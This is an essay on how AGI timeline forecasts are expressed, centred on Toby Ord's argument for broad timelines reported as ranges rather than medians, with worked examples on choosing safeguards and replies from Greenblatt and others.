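A forecast that reads only "AGI 2027" leaves AGI undefined, and the year could be a median, a mode or a claim of certainty. If a company announces AGI in 2027 and its critics disagree, both the forecaster and the critics can claim to be right. *2025 in AI predictions* collects several statements of this kind. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, and no later event could settle whether that was true. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted that one or more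 companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. His forecast is more useful because anyone can check whether a company has made the claim, though that would not settle whether the claim was correct.

Precise criteria can exclude an achievement or delay its recognition. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) counts a solution only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal has published the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5 percent chance of such a solution before 2030 and a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's collaboration with Claude may not qualify as independent work, and journals can take years to review a long proof. The question could therefore stay open long after the mathematics is settled, and its resolution date will partly depend on how fast journals work.

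## Toby Ord's proposal to report a range instead of a median

Even a forecast with precise criteria can mislead people if it gives only one date. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, with substantial probability both on the next few years and on dates decades away. He thinks an 80 percent interval is a decent way to express this, unlike a single year.

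### The case for a wide distribution

Ord's main argument is that someone with a narrow distribution has to dismiss many informed people who may well be right. Informed people have disagreed about the date for years, and they bring different kinds of knowledge. AI researchers know the technology, for example, while economists have studied earlier waves of automation. When two experts disagree, each has the better view about half the time.

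A little doubt about one's own forecast can widen it a lot, and people who hear only the median would hardly notice. Suppose a forecaster has a lognormal distribution with a median 4 years away and an 80 percent interval from 2.1 to 7.6 years. A colleague's distribution has the same shape, but its median is 20 years away. If the forecaster gives the colleague a 20 percent chance of being right, the combined median moves only from 4 years to 4.7, while the 90 percent date moves from 7.6 years to 20.

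Ord also points out that many forecasters with early medians already have wide distributions. His main example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, which had a median of 2030 but an 80 percent interval running past 2050. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded that July, Ord put Kokotajlo's latest interval at nine months to 14 years, which makes the late end about 20 times as far away as the early end. Ord's own median is 2038, and his interval runs from 3 to 100 years, a ratio of 33. The same ratio is 3.6 for the narrow lognormal forecast in the earlier examples and 47 for the wide one.

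Ord's example of Kokotajlo is now out of date, but an early median still doesn't imply a narrow distribution. In November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave individual estimates of 35 to 65 percent that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Even a forecaster who gave 65 percent has 35 percent left for later dates, and could spread it over three years or fifty.

Ord also argues that a single year misleads people. Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution gave a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. Anyone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong one. Listeners also tend to treat a named year as a deadline. Ord expects some of them to dismiss the whole field if 2027 passes without incident, even though Kokotajlo and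 colleagues have explained that 2027 was only their most likely year.

Some apparent disagreements may come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person might say that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that it will more likely take 10 to 20 years, but Ord believes both.

### A safeguard that takes three years to build

A simple decision shows what a median can leave out. On 1 January 2027, a government can start building a safeguard that costs 1 unit and takes three years. If the milestone arrives before the safeguard is ready, the damage will cost 20 units. The two lognormal forecasters both have a median nine years away, but the narrow one gives a 1.4 percent chance of arrival within three years and the wide one gives 23.2 percent. The expected loss from having no safeguard in those years is

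20 × 0.014 = 0.3 units for the narrow forecast

20 × 0.232 = 4.6 units for the wide forecast

Now suppose the government could instead buy a quicker version, which costs 3 units and takes one year:

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within one year | almost zero | 7.1% |
| Chance of arrival within three years | 1.4% | 23.2% |
| Ordinary version, price plus expected loss | 1.3 | 5.6 |
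| Quick version, price plus expected loss | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The ordinary version is the better choice under the narrow forecast, and the quick version is better under the wide one. A government that knew only the forecasts' shared median of 2036 could not tell which version to choose.

It could still rule out doing nothing for now. Starting the ordinary version a year later would add 0.8 units of expected loss under the narrow forecast and 1.2 under the wide one. The only saving would come from paying 1 unit a year later, which is worth much less than the added loss.

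A range would have settled the planner's choice with the narrow forecast but not with the wide one. The narrow forecaster's 80 percent interval starts in 2031, so the chance of arrival before 2030 must be below 10 percent. The quick version can then prevent less than 2 units of expected loss, which doesn't justify the 2 extra units it costs. The wide forecaster's interval starts in 2028 and the median is 2036, which shows only that the chance by 2030 is between 10 and 50 percent. The 20 and 80 percent dates that Adamczewski proposed for survey results have the same limitation. A range is a better default than a median, but a planner who knows which date matters should ask for the probability by that date.

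Ord's own forecast is almost exactly on the borderline. His 10 percent chance within three years means an expected loss of 2 units. The quick version would prevent slightly less than that because it also takes time to build, so a very broad distribution doesn't automatically justify emergency spending.

### Projects that need five or twenty years

The late end of the range matters for slower projects. This is the chance that a project started at the beginning of 2027 will be finished before the milestone arrives:

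| Time the project needs | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 99% | 77% |
| 5 years | 88% | 65% |
| 9 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 6% | 30% |

Under the wide forecast, a 20-year research programme is five times as likely to finish in time, but a three-year project is also much more likely to run out of time. Taking uncertainty seriously can therefore mean preparing more for both early and late arrival.

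Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says people give too much weight to how much they would regret the wasted years if such AI arrived just after they finished the manuscript, and too little to the book's expected value.

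Ord still considers AI timelines relevant to choosing between options. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would remain the best about half the time after they allowed for AI.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the interview, describes his preferred solution as a portfolio in which people specialise and somebody works on each plausible timeframe, so no one has to prepare for every date. People who can do useful work this year should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

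### When the median is enough

Some decisions depend only on the median. Suppose a five-year project would do twice as much good as one that pays off immediately, but would be worthless if the milestone arrived first. The five-year project is the better choice if the chance of arrival within five years is below 50 percent, meaning the median is more than five years away. The narrow and wide forecasters both have a median nine years away, so they would choose the long project, and neither needs to state a range. If the project were only 1.2 times as good, the cut-off would be about 17 percent, and they would disagree.

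A median also works well for tracking how one person's forecast for a fixed milestone changes. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because the forecaster and the milestone were the same, readers could see the direction and rough size of the change from the two dates.

If readers already know the width of a forecast and have reason to think it hasn't changed, they can use a new median to update the other probabilities. When the wide forecaster's median moves from 9 years away to 7.5 and the spread stays at 1.5, the chance of arrival within three years rises from 23 to 27 percent. So a forecaster could publish a full distribution occasionally and only medians in between. This stops working when the conditions change, as the AI Futures Project's did in August 2026.

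### Does a wide range justify any plan?

A minister who hears that AI might arrive next year or in 25 years could pick whichever date suits existing policy and claim expert support for it, which Ord calls a serious mistake. If a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't plan as if it won't erupt just because some experts think it won't. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

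Ord thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because the uncertainty probably won't go away until the events are under way. By then only crude responses will be possible.

This answers the objection only if the minister also hears how likely the different dates are. Ord thinks "we don't know" is the best short summary of when AI will arrive, and it is more honest than "four years". But it could describe either the narrow or the wide forecast, and the two call for different safeguards. When a reader of the essay asked what to tell people who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is easy to understand and gives two dates instead of one, but a listener could take "can't rule out" to mean 1 percent or 25 percent, so officials setting a budget also need the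 probability.

A range can also be wide for reasons that have little to do with technical progress. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, suspected that forecasters who had modelled fast scenarios in detail had thought much less about their late dates. He also asked whether a date after 2050 meant that AI would still be technically impossible or that a war had delayed it. Ord replied that most people need a forecast of when AI will exist that includes the chance that governments decide not to build it, though he accepted that this depends on the use. Someone building a safeguard should account for the possibility that a ban will delay the milestone, but a government deciding whether to impose the ban needs to know what would happen without it.

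Ord's choice of milestone also widens his range somewhat. AI might be able to take over the world years before or after it doubles the speed of progress, so two people could agree with him about what will happen and still put his milestone in different years. He prefers it because it tracks the deadline for making AI safe, which a more precise milestone, such as the automation of remote jobs, might not.

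### How much to defer to other experts

People who have studied the question closely may see no reason to average their forecasts with everyone else's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in reply to Ord's essay that deferring to other experts hardly moved his timelines later. It widened his distribution only a bit and also raised his probability of very early dates.

Ord's claim that the other expert is right half the time holds for two experts picked at random, when nobody can tell which is better informed, but not when one has found an error in the other's model or has seen newer evidence. A forecast from 2023, for instance, should get little weight compared with one by an equally good forecaster who has read METR's November 2026 report. Experts who rely on the same trends and read each other's work also provide less evidence than the same number of experts working independently.

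But ignoring other experts almost completely requires a lot of confidence. In the earlier example, even a 12 percent chance that the colleague was right would move the 90 percent date from 7.6 years to about 14. Forecasters can reach a wide distribution without giving every expert equal weight, and those who stay narrow should be able to say what the others have missed.

### Should early arrival count for more?

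Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. In a comment Wiblin read out in the interview, he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 percent within five. He also argued that work aimed at early arrival does more good because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Much of that work will still be useful if AI comes later.

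This argument is about leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a particular time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering leverage separately from the probability of that arrival time. The forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, accepts that early arrival is more neglected and riskier, but argues that there are major considerations on the other side. The note is rough, and its authors are not very confident in its conclusions.

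In the safeguard example, extra leverage means a larger loss if AI arrives while the government is unprepared. The quick version costs 2 units more than the ordinary one, so it is worth buying if

loss × (chance within three years − chance within one year) > 2

For the wide forecast, the difference between the two chances is 16 percentage points, so any loss above about 12.5 units is enough. For the narrow forecast, the loss has to exceed 143 units, about seven times the 20 in the example. Giving early arrival extra weight can therefore change the decision, but the weight needed depends on the probability of early arrival, which the median doesn't give.

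Ord agreed with most of Greenblatt's points but denied that they apply to everyone. Someone with a 50 percent chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 may do more good by pursuing it than by switching to something quicker. He thinks governments prepare far too little for early arrival, while some people who already work on AI safety are betting on it rather than hedging. If both are true, the two groups would need opposite advice.

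### One distribution or a set of them

Some critics accept that the date is very uncertain but object to any single distribution, however wide. They think the evidence supports only a set of distributions, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities.

A forecaster with a wide distribution can still give a precise probability, such as exactly 23.2 percent for arrival by 2030. Someone with imprecise probabilities might say that the chance is between 5 and 30 percent, with no reason to favour any figure in that range. Forecasters often have to set parameters by intuition, and one who hesitates between 40 and 50 for a median may have no good reason to prefer either. The critics would keep the whole range from 40 to 50. They can still reject some values, such as a median for AGI that is too late to fit the current speed of progress.

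Critics of precise AGI forecasts argue that people develop reliable intuitions through feedback. Superforecasters get it regularly on elections and wars, but nobody has had any on the arrival of AGI. Defenders answer that forecasters have done reasonably well as events have become less familiar, and that exact numbers make the reasoning behind a model easier to inspect. The critics reply that good results elsewhere don't show how precise a forecast of AGI can be, and that forecasters can explain a model just as clearly while giving a range for each parameter.

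The dispute can affect what people should do. Suppose the government thinks either the narrow or the wide forecast could be right. The quick safeguard has the lower expected cost if the government gives the wide forecast a weight above 59 percent, and the ordinary safeguard does if the weight is below that. A planner who uses precise probabilities has to choose a weight, but it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 55 percent from 65 percent.

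A planner who won't choose between the narrow and wide forecasts needs some other rule. One option is to minimise the worst expected cost. This favours the quick version, whose expected cost is at most 4.4 units, compared with 5.6 for the ordinary one. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning the extra expected cost of having chosen the wrong version. This favours the ordinary version, because choosing it adds 1.2 units if the wide forecast is right, while choosing the quick version adds 1.7 if the narrow forecast is right. Both rules are reasonable, so imprecise probabilities can leave a planner without a clear answer.

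That may be an accurate description of the planner's position. Either forecast is a good reason to start building now, and the evidence for starting is much stronger than the evidence for choosing one version over the other. The critics' view suggests reporting probabilities as ranges when nothing supports an exact figure. The government could see from "between 5 and 30 percent by 2030" that its choice of safeguard is a close call, but it could not see that from "23.2 percent."
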